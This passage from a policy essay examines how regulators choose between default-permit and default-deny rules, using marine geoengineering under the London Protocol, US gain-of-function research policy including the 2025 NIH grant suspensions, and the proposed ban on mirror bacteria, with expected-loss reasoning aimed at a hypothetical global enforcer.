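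In March the team said it doubted fertilisation would remove significant amounts of carbon dioxide, as The Local's *Controversial German polar experiment fails* (2009) reported. This was bad news for anyone hoping to sell carbon credits, and it came from an experiment that opponents of fertilisation had tried to stop. Gabriel's ministry may still have been right to want independent monitoring, but a ban would have prevented one of the better tests of whether fertilisation could be a cheap climate remedy.

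### The 2013 amendment

The Protocol's parties adopted an amendment in 2013 to make their rules on geoengineering binding. It covers interventions that could cause harm, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe harm. The amendment forbids placing matter in the sea for the geoengineering activities listed in its Annex 4, unless the listing allows a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only entry, and only legitimate research can get a permit. The amendment does not restrict techniques missing from the annex, whereas the Protocol bans the dumping of any material it does not list as allowed. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes Annex 4 as a "positive list" of methods, of which only those that have proved safe may proceed, which is nearly the opposite of how the amendment works.

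The lobbying over Annex 4 makes sense only if the annex is not a list of permitted methods. In October 2024 the parties considered a draft resolution that would have extended it to some other ways of removing carbon dioxide. Ocean Visions, an American organization that supports research on such methods, urged them not to act. Its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution at the 46th Consultative Meeting* (2024) warned of "a direct negative impact". If the annex listed permitted methods, the organization would presumably have wanted the ones it supports to be included.

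The amendment is not in force. OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, lists nine acceptances in its *Feeder Report 2026*: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Dixon says 37 of the 55 parties must accept the amendment for it to come into force, but OSPAR records a 56th party by November 2025, which would raise the requirement to 38. Three states accepted the amendment in the year before Dixon wrote. At that pace it would come into force around 2035, and it would bind only the states that had accepted it.

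Meanwhile the parties have been considering four more techniques:

- ocean alkalinity enhancement, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide
- sinking seaweed or other biomass to store its carbon in the deep sea
- spreading reflective materials on the surface of the ocean
- marine cloud brightening, which sprays sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight

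Dixon reports that states had proposed adding three of these to the amendment and were still considering cloud brightening. They also disagreed about whether they could amend an amendment that was not yet in force. Once it is in force, changes to Annex 4 should take only 100 days, as other annex changes do. As a workaround, a draft from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering (2024), a working group of the parties, included an optional passage recommending that states apply the new listings voluntarily in the meantime.

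In October 2025 the parties left the matter undecided, agreeing to keep refining the definitions and to "identify options for the listing of the new techniques", according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. They scheduled their next meeting for October 2026. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026), by Irina Marinov and Lillian Miller, proposes a new authority under the UN's law of the sea to fill the gaps.

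### What the default changes

| Rule | What is on the list | What happens to anything else of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| London Convention, 1972 | Wastes that nobody may dump, and wastes that need a special permit | Needs a general permit |
| London Protocol, 1996 | Wastes that may receive a permit | Nobody may dump it |
| Amendment of 2013, not in force | Geoengineering techniques under control | The amendment does not restrict it |
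| German law on marine geoengineering | Ocean fertilisation for research | Nobody may do it |

When evidence is poor, as it usually is for the ocean, the default determines who loses. The 2024 draft describes knowledge of the new techniques as "insufficient to justify activities other than legitimate scientific research". That would be enough to stop a company if anything unlisted were banned, but if anything unlisted were allowed, the company could reply, just as accurately, that too little was known to show that its method did any harm.

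Changing the default also changes how many decisions the regulator must make. Under default-permit it reviews the activities that somebody fears, while under default-deny it must review every activity that somebody wants to carry out. Few people want to dump a new kind of waste, so the Protocol's parties have had few such proposals to review. In 2019 a UN scientific group reviewed 27 proposed geoengineering techniques. The parties have spent several years on four of them and are still working on the definitions. If every technique needed their approval before anyone could try it, most of the 27 would probably still be waiting.

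Scientists publish roughly three million papers a year. If a global enforcer had to approve the work behind each one, it would need more than 13,000 reviewers, each handling one a day, and most of them would spend their careers approving harmless work. It would be much more practical to use default-deny only for a small field close to a known danger, as MIRI's draft does with its list of approved techniques for mid-sized AI training runs.

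Delay is a problem under both defaults, but it harms different people. The correction on carbon dioxide exports and the geoengineering amendment both need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and both have been stuck for more than a decade. The first delay held up companies that wanted to store carbon, while the second has left geoengineering companies without binding international rules. OSPAR cites a count of more than fifty start-ups working on marine carbon removal by 2025, about twice as many as in 2020, and some were already selling credits in advance. It is better for delay to hold up companies when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but it may not be when the worst outcome is a damaged patch of seabed.

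Default-deny is usually better at stopping dangers that nobody foresaw, because nobody has to recognize a danger to ban it. It also stops unforeseen benefits for the same reason, and it misses new dangers that fall outside its categories. Planetary Technologies tested alkalinity enhancement in Cornwall by adding minerals through the local wastewater system. The 2013 amendment covers matter placed from vessels, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea, so it would probably not cover minerals released through a pipe from shore, even if Annex 4 listed alkalinity enhancement.

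### How much certainty default-deny provides

Default-deny gives certainty about ordinary waste. A ship's captain can read the reverse list and know that industrial chemicals must stay on board. People sometimes defend default-deny for this certainty, while conceding that it requires regulators to consider everything new.

Geoengineering shifted the uncertainty to the definitions. A company that sinks farmed seaweed could argue that it is not disposing of anything, or that seaweed is "organic material of natural origin" and so already on the reverse list. It could also call its project research. OSPAR reports that many start-ups blur the boundary between research and deployment. The parties plan to define economic gain for their research test, starting from the idea that nobody should profit directly from an experiment or its outcomes. That rule would be clear, but it would also exclude useful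 experiments by companies with no other way to pay for them.

Germany has gone furthest in making the law certain. In 2020–2021 it amended its laws to prohibit all marine geoengineering except fertilisation for research. Fertilisation had caused the original alarm, but it was exempted because it was the only technique for which the parties had written a procedure. The government is now revising the law to allow research on other techniques. Britain instead regulates each project under its existing rules, according to the risk, and can suspend one immediately. OSPAR finds that alkalinity trials in the region cluster in the United Kingdom, though the law may be only one of several reasons. British regulation has not let every trial through. Planetary's proposal for a second trial was withdrawn after public opposition, pending more information for the regulator.

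The second half of the claim is true of default-deny, but it distinguishes default-deny from default-permit less than it seems to. The parties took up geoengineering under both defaults. Columbia Law School's *Climate Governance under the London Convention and Protocol* (2025) describes how their discussions began with fertilisation and spread to other techniques, although the binding rules they had in mind would restrict only listed techniques. Default-permit lets a regulator ignore a new technique until somebody complains, but new techniques in this field generally draw complaints.

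### Designs between the two

An exemption for small experiments is the obvious compromise, but its definition of "small" has to fit the science. The 2008 biodiversity decision exempted small studies in coastal waters, but most fertilisation proposals concern remote regions such as the Southern Ocean, where the plankton lack iron. The exemption therefore allowed research mainly where it would have been least informative. A limit on the amount of iron or the area affected would have made more sense. Even that kind of limit would not work for a technology that could cause a catastrophe by spreading or copying itself, because a small experiment could cause a large accident.

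Such provisional rules can also last a long time. In November 2026 the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that opposes geoengineering, urged governments to uphold the biodiversity convention's "de facto moratorium", which it reads as covering all climate geoengineering, and to avoid vague terms such as "Ocean Climate Solutions", which it regards as loopholes.

A regulator can also phase in a stricter default. States that join the Protocol may ask for a transitional period of up to five years before they comply fully, according to the text reproduced by i-law, a legal database. A global enforcer could allow a similar period when it extends default-deny to a new field, so that laboratories can finish low-risk projects while it examines them.

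Time limits can partly make up for a regulator's slowness. Under the Protocol, a state that does not object to an annex change within 100 days is counted as accepting it, but silence on an amendment to the articles counts as refusal. This difference probably explains much of why the parties could add carbon dioxide to the reverse list within months but have not brought the export correction into force in sixteen years. Silence also counted as consent in the earlier version of MIRI's treaty, but for individual training runs.

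Approving proposals automatically when officials miss a deadline gives them a reason to hurry and prevents an overworked office from accidentally banning research through delay. This rule would be reckless for research that might kill a large share of humanity, since a project could go ahead just because an official was on holiday. A global enforcer could treat silence as approval for low-risk proposals and as refusal for the few that might be catastrophic, but someone would have to sort the proposals by risk before anyone had examined them properly.

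## Rules for dangerous pathogen research in the United States and the pull towards overclassifying

Since 2011, American officials have been sorting one small field of biology by risk. The field, often called gain-of-function research, consists of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. It is probably the closest of all the work governments already classify to what a narrow global enforcer would have to judge, because a virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill people in every country. The American rules apply mainly to scientists and institutions that take federal money. Officials have rewritten the definition of dangerous work several times, and it now covers much more than it did at first.

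### The definitions since 2011

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. A federal advisory board urged two journals to withhold the details, then reversed itself, and both papers came out in 2012. Flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily paused such work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The government has since issued six main sets of rules.

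| Rule | Research it covers | Who applies it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Seven kinds of result, in work on 15 listed germs and toxins | Funding agencies, and later universities | Extra review |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Work that makes influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious among mammals through the air | NIH | No new federal money |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work likely to create an enhanced germ that would spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease | NIH, then a health department panel | Review before funding |
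| Policy of May 2024 | A longer dual-use list, and enhanced germs that could threaten public health even if they are less deadly | Researchers, universities and funding agencies | Review before funding |
| Executive order, May 2025 | The seven kinds of result, in any infectious agent or toxin, if the consequences for society could be significant | NIH, for the grants it funds | Suspension, or termination for some foreign work |
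| Policy of July 2026 | Much the same, plus work with a substantial risk of such a result | Researchers, universities, funding agencies and one federal review body | No federal money |

The seven kinds of result hardly changed between 2012 and 2026, but the rules that use them became broader. The seven include making a germ more harmful, making it resistant to useful drugs, and changing which hosts it can infect. In 2012 officials used them to choose which work on 15 agents deserved a closer look. Now they apply to any biological agent, and research that meets the definition loses its funding.

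The early rules affected few projects. The 2014 pause, which MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) called unusual, stopped 21 projects, and NIH let 10 of them resume over the next three years. Under the 2017 framework, the health department's panel reviewed only three projects in its first several years. The 2024 policy had no time to affect any projects, because President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the instructions for carrying it out.

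Small numbers can mean that a definition is narrow or that officials are reading it generously. In 2016 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, reported plans for experiments with hybrid viruses. NIH managers referred the plans to a committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that the 2014 pause did not apply because the hybrids were so different from the SARS virus known to infect humans. NIH let the work proceed on the condition that it would stop if certain results occurred. NIH later described this condition as an extra layer of oversight, but The Intercept (2021) found that Daszak had suggested the condition's wording.

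The 2017 definition also had a gap. It covered only germs that were both very contagious and very deadly, so it could miss a virus like the one that causes Covid, which kills a small share of the people it infects. In 2022 the government's advisers proposed reviewing work on less deadly germs too (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The 2024 policy did so, though it was narrower than a version officials had floated the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for a decade, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects. The 2024 definition seems to have been the best of the six, but nobody got to see how it worked.

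### The 2025 review of NIH's grants

The executive order required agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. NIH (2025) announced on 18 June that it would suspend this research immediately, and would terminate such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. NIH gave scientists until 30 June to check their projects against the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

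NIH also searched its own grants. By July it had suspended more than 40, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had sent the White House a letter flagging 172 more for possible suspension. These figures come from Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. The group counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended, although tuberculosis was not one of the 15 agents on the 2012 list.

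Twelve of the 22 fell under the clause about drug resistance. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium. Patients already carry drug-resistant tuberculosis, and scientists have to study the resistance to defeat it. The clause does not distinguish well between creating a new resistant strain and working on an existing one.

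The Washington Post reported that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement saying that staff at the agency's infectious disease institute had listed every project that might fall under the definition, but had then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli made them submit the full list. Both sides therefore accept that specialists had cleared some of the projects, but disagree about whether they should have been allowed to clear any before the pause began.

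NIH's position would be reasonable if the pause had been short, because officials without a settled definition can sensibly stop all doubtful research for a few weeks while they write one. But more than a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all the identified projects paused until the agency had written guidance for the new policy. That guidance was due in mid-November 2026, by which time a project suspended in July 2025 would have lost sixteen months, more than a quarter of a five-year grant. A laboratory cannot easily keep its staff and samples that long without money, so for some of these projects the pause probably had the same effect as a ban.

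The suspended and flagged grants made up well under 1 per cent of the roughly 50,000 that NIH funds, so the order did not give officials control over medical research in general. But it stopped a lot of the research on one disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) protested that the suspended work already received close scrutiny.

### The 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the order's temporary definition. Its drafters describe it as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven results, if that research could have "significant negative societal consequences". They may fund "potential" cases once a single federal body has reviewed them and confirmed that they do not meet the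 definition.

A scientist must first decide whether her proposal might fall under the policy, and attest to her answer in writing. If it might, she and a university committee write an analysis of the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the work, they also write a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot produce a forbidden result. The federal body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. Work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can get a decision within 30 days. The policy describes no way to appeal a refusal. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

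The policy covers harms much smaller than the ones a narrow global enforcer would exist to prevent. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, trade losses for an important farm commodity, and combined damage to sectors such as tourism, hunting and fishing. The policy also prohibits federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", which would include a study of frog migration. That clause is about foreign policy and has little to do with pathogens.

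The policy is surprisingly lenient about probability. A project has the "potential" for a forbidden result only if experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", and the definition excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a virus much more contagious would presumably escape review.

In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the outcome could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry out the policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Both readings fit the text, because how restrictive the policy is depends almost entirely on how the review body interprets "substantial", "significant" and "non-trivial".

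### When a ban is worth its cost

Overclassification can be the right choice. Suppose that permitting a catastrophic project causes a loss of H, banning a harmless one causes a loss of B, and p is the probability that a given project is catastrophic. The expected loss is pH from permitting the project and (1 − p)B from banning it, because a ban causes a loss only if the project was harmless. Banning has the lower expected loss when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or when p is greater than B/(B + H).

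If a lost project costs society $10 million and a man-made pandemic costs $10 trillion, H is a million times B, and an enforcer should ban any project with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the pandemic. Very few experts can tell a one-in-a-million risk from no risk.

Suppose that one project in 10,000 is catastrophic, and that the enforcer has a better screen than any that exists for biology, one that catches 99 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of safe ones. Among 10,000 projects, the screen would flag about 500 safe ones and at most one dangerous one. A scientist whose work is flagged could therefore truthfully say that it is almost certainly safe.

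This is a good argument against treating a flag as proof of guilt, but not against the ban. Each flagged project has about a one in 500 chance of being the catastrophic one, which is roughly two thousand times the threshold. On average, banning them all gives up 500 B and saves about 990,000 B.

The screen clears about 9,500 projects. Because it misses 1 per cent of dangerous projects, each cleared project still has slightly more than one chance in a million of being catastrophic. This is also above the threshold, so the enforcer should ban the entire field, and the screen makes no difference. If H were 900,000 times B instead of a million, the enforcer could leave the cleared projects alone. In this example, a 10 per cent change in H determines whether the enforcer bans 5 per cent of the field or all of it, and nobody can estimate the harm from a pandemic anywhere near that precisely.

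Under the formula, a ban is much harder to justify when the possible harm is smaller. If the worst outcome is only a hundred times as bad as losing a project, which might be true of some trade losses, a ban makes sense only when the probability of that outcome is above about 1 per cent, and even the flagged projects should go ahead. An enforcer will ban far too much if it applies a threshold meant for extinction to research that threatens only agricultural trade.

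### Who gets the blame

The formula assumes that officials count both the harm from research they approve and the benefits lost from research they refuse, but in practice they will usually hear only about the harm. If an approved experiment starts an epidemic, investigators can find the reviewer's signature on the form. But nobody will ever know if she refused an experiment that would have led to a vaccine, so the people who would have been vaccinated cannot complain.

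The 2026 policy adds to this pressure. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous, but no provision has it check for work wrongly declared dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognize and report a forbidden result can lose her funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and her university may face the same penalty. She has some reason not to over-report, since a flag means paperwork and delay, but her university has more to lose from one missed case than from many needless reviews.

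Drug regulation gives the longest record of how this works. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal, while no reviewer has become famous for approving a good drug a year early. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too, and the size of the effect remains in dispute.

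The agency did change when the people harmed by delay became visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and it created quicker routes to approval for serious diseases. Some of those activists founded Treatment Action Group, which is now protesting against the tuberculosis suspensions. But this kind of pressure depends on patients who already have the disease. Nobody is ill yet with the next pandemic virus, so research on it will have fewer defenders than tuberculosis research.

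The EcoHealth case shows that reviewers can also be too lenient. NIH officials worked with a grantee to keep a project going, and for years the government's rules caught almost nothing. One plausible explanation is the conflict of interest that Chargaff had complained about decades earlier, since NIH could not flag a project without admitting that it had funded something dangerous. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to give the reviews to an independent agency that would cover every department. That would remove the conflict of interest. But like a global enforcer, the new agency would be blamed for accidents and get no credit for discoveries, so it would probably lean towards refusing research.

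Fear of blame would also make an enforcer strict about embarrassing accidents without necessarily making it careful about extinction. Officials can expect an inquiry after an outbreak that kills a thousand people, but nobody would be left to investigate one that killed everybody.

### Cheap review instead of a ban

The most practical reply to the base-rate problem is that flagged projects can be reviewed instead of banned. A 90-day review takes up about 5 per cent of a five-year grant, so reviewing 500 harmless projects would lose roughly as much research time as banning 25 of them. That is much better than banning all 500, provided that the reviewers can then safely release most of what they see.

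Suppose the stakes are a million to one, and a second review is as accurate as the first screen and makes independent mistakes. It would release about 475 harmless projects, with a 1 per cent chance that the catastrophic project was among them. The releases would save 475 B, but the expected loss from the remaining risk would be about 9,900 B. The second review would have to miss fewer than one dangerous project in 2,000 for the releases to be worth it. At stakes of ten thousand to one, a second review as accurate as the first screen would be good enough.

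Reviewers have an advantage over a screening test because they can change a project as well as judge it. They can ask for a weakened strain, a safer laboratory or a different way of answering the same question. The 2026 policy's risk plans are supposed to lead to such changes, and they may be the most useful part of the policy. But this depends on reviews being quick, and the long suspension of the NIH grants gives reason to doubt that they will be.

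### Research that might prevent a catastrophe

The formula also treats a banned project as a modest loss, but some projects might prevent the kind of disaster the enforcer is worried about. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

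Let q be the chance that a project would prevent a catastrophe as bad as the one it might cause. Banning the project then forgoes an expected benefit of about qH, which may be far more than the project's price. H appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the enforcer should ban the project only if it is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. This removes the one-in-a-million threshold and most of the argument for banning projects on slight suspicion.

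The weak point is q. A project prevents a catastrophe only if no one else's work would have done so in time, and scientists who want funding will tend to be optimistic about that. Defenders of the H5N1 experiments hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for, but surveillance and vaccine research might have protected people without creating a more contagious virus. The reply is much more convincing for tuberculosis, which killed 1.3 million people in a year, according to Treatment Action Group. If the suspensions cause a one-month delay in a treatment that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, more than 10,000 people will die as a result. Studying resistance that already exists seems unlikely to do comparable damage.

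### Critics who want stricter rules

Some specialists think the bigger problem is that the rules cover too little. An article on the 2024 policy called the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The school's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that when Boston University was criticized over a coronavirus experiment in 2022, its officials replied that the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the study.

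The 2026 policy deals with this only in part. Universities that receive federal money for life sciences must now check their privately funded work too and report the dangerous cases every year. Laboratories with no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy, and are warned that ignoring it may affect their chances of federal funding later. Its drafters concede that stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

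These critics and the tuberculosis researchers may both be right. Since 2012 the government has mostly widened the range of experiments its rules cover, and has done less to extend those rules to more laboratories. Rules with a narrow definition that applied to every laboratory, whoever funded the work, would probably have covered more of the experiments that worry Lipsitch without affecting the tuberculosis grants.

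## Mirror bacteria and when to judge a technology dangerous

American officials began writing special rules for dangerous pathogen research only after scientists had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. If they had acted earlier, they would have had more influence over the experiments but known less about them. A narrow global enforcer would face the same tradeoff in every new field.

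The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, whole industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead, which oil companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s. By the time most governments accepted that it was poisoning people, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

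Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He advised people who must decide in ignorance to keep their decisions correctable by choosing options where mistakes show up quickly, cost little and are easy to reverse. For example, a country unsure how much electricity it will need should prefer several small power stations to a single large one that takes ten years to build.

This remedy works only if people can survive the first mistake and undo it. Leaded petrol did harm for decades, but drivers who switched to unleaded stopped adding to it. An organism that spread through soil and sea would keep multiplying even after its makers recognized their mistake.

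Correctability still gives some guidance in such a case, because a ban can also be judged by how easily it can be reversed. A government can lift a ban on making an organism but cannot recall the organism, so Collingridge's rule favours the ban. The rule is less helpful about the years of ordinary research that come before the organism, since a government can stop that research at almost any point, and stopping it too early also does harm.

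### The warning of December 2024

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would work like an ordinary bacterium, but with all of them reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not turn existing life into mirror life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

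Scientists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms might resist attack from normal life. The US National Science Foundation still made two grants in 2019, totaling nearly $4 million, for work to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries called for work on creating mirror bacteria to stop. Some had hoped to create the bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risks were serious. Their article in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarized a 299-page technical report.

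Their main concern was that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which recognize invaders largely by molecular shape. To mount a full response, the body has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. James Smith, one of the signatories, later argued that people who lack a single important immune pathway often die young, so a microbe that weakened several at once might be very dangerous. Animals share many of these immune mechanisms, so one mirror bacterium might infect many species. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

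The authors wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Infections on that scale would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but the article gives no probability for them. The authors saw little prospect of a cure on the necessary scale. According to the technical report, as quoted by Micah Hanks of The Debrief, releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria has "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

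The article put mirror life at least a decade away. Two coauthors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

Adamala and colleagues wanted governments to ban research that aims to create mirror bacteria, even weakened strains that could not live outside a laboratory. They also proposed earlier stopping points, at a complete mirror genome and at a full set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, and wanted most work on non-mirror synthetic cells to continue. The ban would hold unless "compelling evidence" of safety emerged, but they did not say who would judge it.

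### Meetings, reports and refusals to fund

Several of the signatories organized the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supported meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop in Washington that September. The positions below come mostly from the workshop's proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), and from *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The British roundtable's conclusion comes from the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*.

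| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Expert roundtable at the UK Government Office for Science, January 2025 | Prevent the development of mirror organisms that can replicate |
| Signatories at a 2025 conference marking the Asilomar meeting | Do not create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, July 2025 | A precautionary global moratorium |
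| Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | The risks may be serious, but research on mirror molecules for medicine is valuable |
| UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, October 2025 | Adds mirror biology to its guidance on research that others could misuse |
| Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy | No money for research towards mirror organisms |

In 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* also called for a global forum to define "red lines". None of these statements is legally binding. The funders' refusals have the most direct effect, but they apply only to the funders' own money. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life, which seemed to him "a simple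 ask".

The people who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. They argue that governments cannot adapt their rules as the danger develops, because there would be few reliable early signs, and that reacting afterwards may be useless, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror life. This may be worth having, but it would give warning only after mirror life already existed.

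Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is making it, and to work openly with China. They consider secrecy infeasible and destabilizing. Their plan includes monitoring and verification as well as voluntary restraint by scientists.

### The sceptics

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to survive poorly and doubts the value of raising an alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the founder of Aizen Therapeutics, which develops mirror-image drugs, as calling most of the concerns "overblown". He has a commercial interest in the field, although the restrictions proposed in 2024 would not cover products like his.

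Other scientists questioned the immunology. One group wrote in reply to the Science article that immune systems might recognize the mirror versions of the sugars that coat cells. The National Academies proceedings also mention a study suggesting that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins. Nobody has tested this on mirror bacteria. Participants at the Washington workshop held widely different views of the threat, but they agreed that the evidence was thin.

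An official would have to classify mirror bacteria before this dispute ended, but she might not need it settled. By the calculation that applied to pathogen research, even a slight chance of catastrophe can justify a ban. Here the catastrophe could hardly be larger, and a ban would sacrifice little because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Even someone who was 99.9 per cent sure that the organisms would die out harmlessly should oppose making them. This may be why the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" about the organism itself, a remark repeated in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

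Some of the doubt could also be resolved safely. Fady's centre has drawn up experiments to check whether immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and none of them requires a mirror organism or work that would make one easier to create. Biologists were in a worse position with recombinant DNA, because much of the evidence of safety came from doing the work that people feared.

### Where to stop along a chain of legitimate research

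The harder decisions concern research that is useful in itself. Researchers in mirror biology make potential drugs that last longer in the body, while those in a separate field are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither group is trying to create mirror life, but progress in both fields would make it easier to create.

Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, support the ban on mirror bacteria but object that the Science article says little about which earlier research is acceptable. It could be read as permitting everything until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that could someday help make one. The second reading would cover the whole field, since, as they write, "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge." The criticism is a little harsh, since the article did name a mirror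 genome and a set of mirror proteins as stopping points, and two of the five critics had signed it. But a good deal of research lies between a single mirror molecule and a complete mirror genome.

They argue that a line holds when everybody can tell which side an experiment is on and the difference matters morally. For about fifty years, scientists and governments have distinguished changing a patient's genes from changing genes her descendants would inherit. A line between "serious" and other diseases would be weaker, since people disagree about whether deafness counts as a serious disease.

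Of the possible stopping points, they discuss the mirror ribosome most favourably. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror cell could not live without a mirror ribosome. Scientists would know if they had made one, and stopping there would spare most other research. Stopping earlier, at an ordinary ribosome built from scratch, would also block the path to mirror cells, but it would sacrifice useful work on natural proteins. Stopping later, at whole cells that cannot reproduce, would permit work that is already close to disaster.

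Ellington has doubts about the alarm over mirror bacteria, but he suggested at the Washington workshop that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Others want mirror ribosomes because they would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step.

The calculation is harder for mirror ribosomes than it was for mirror bacteria. Suppose that permitting mirror ribosomes raised the chance that somebody eventually killed all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would be 80,000 lives, so the ribosomes would have to save more than that through drugs that nobody could make otherwise. If permitting ordinary synthetic ribosomes raised the chance by 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be 800 lives, which better protein drugs might well outweigh. These probabilities are invented.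 Nobody could measure the real ones, so nobody could prove an official wrong if she made each guess a hundred times higher and forbade far more research.

The added risk from a mirror ribosome also depends on whether anyone can stop people from putting one into a cell. If an enforcer could do that reliably, permitting the ribosome would add hardly any danger. Funders and scientific societies cannot stop a determined laboratory, so they have reason to restrict earlier steps. A strong global enforcer might therefore need a shorter list of restricted research than voluntary bodies do. But it would have to watch laboratories closely enough to catch the last step, so researchers would have more freedom but less privacy. MIRI's drafters made the opposite trade when they preferred a research ban to monitoring everyone's home computer.

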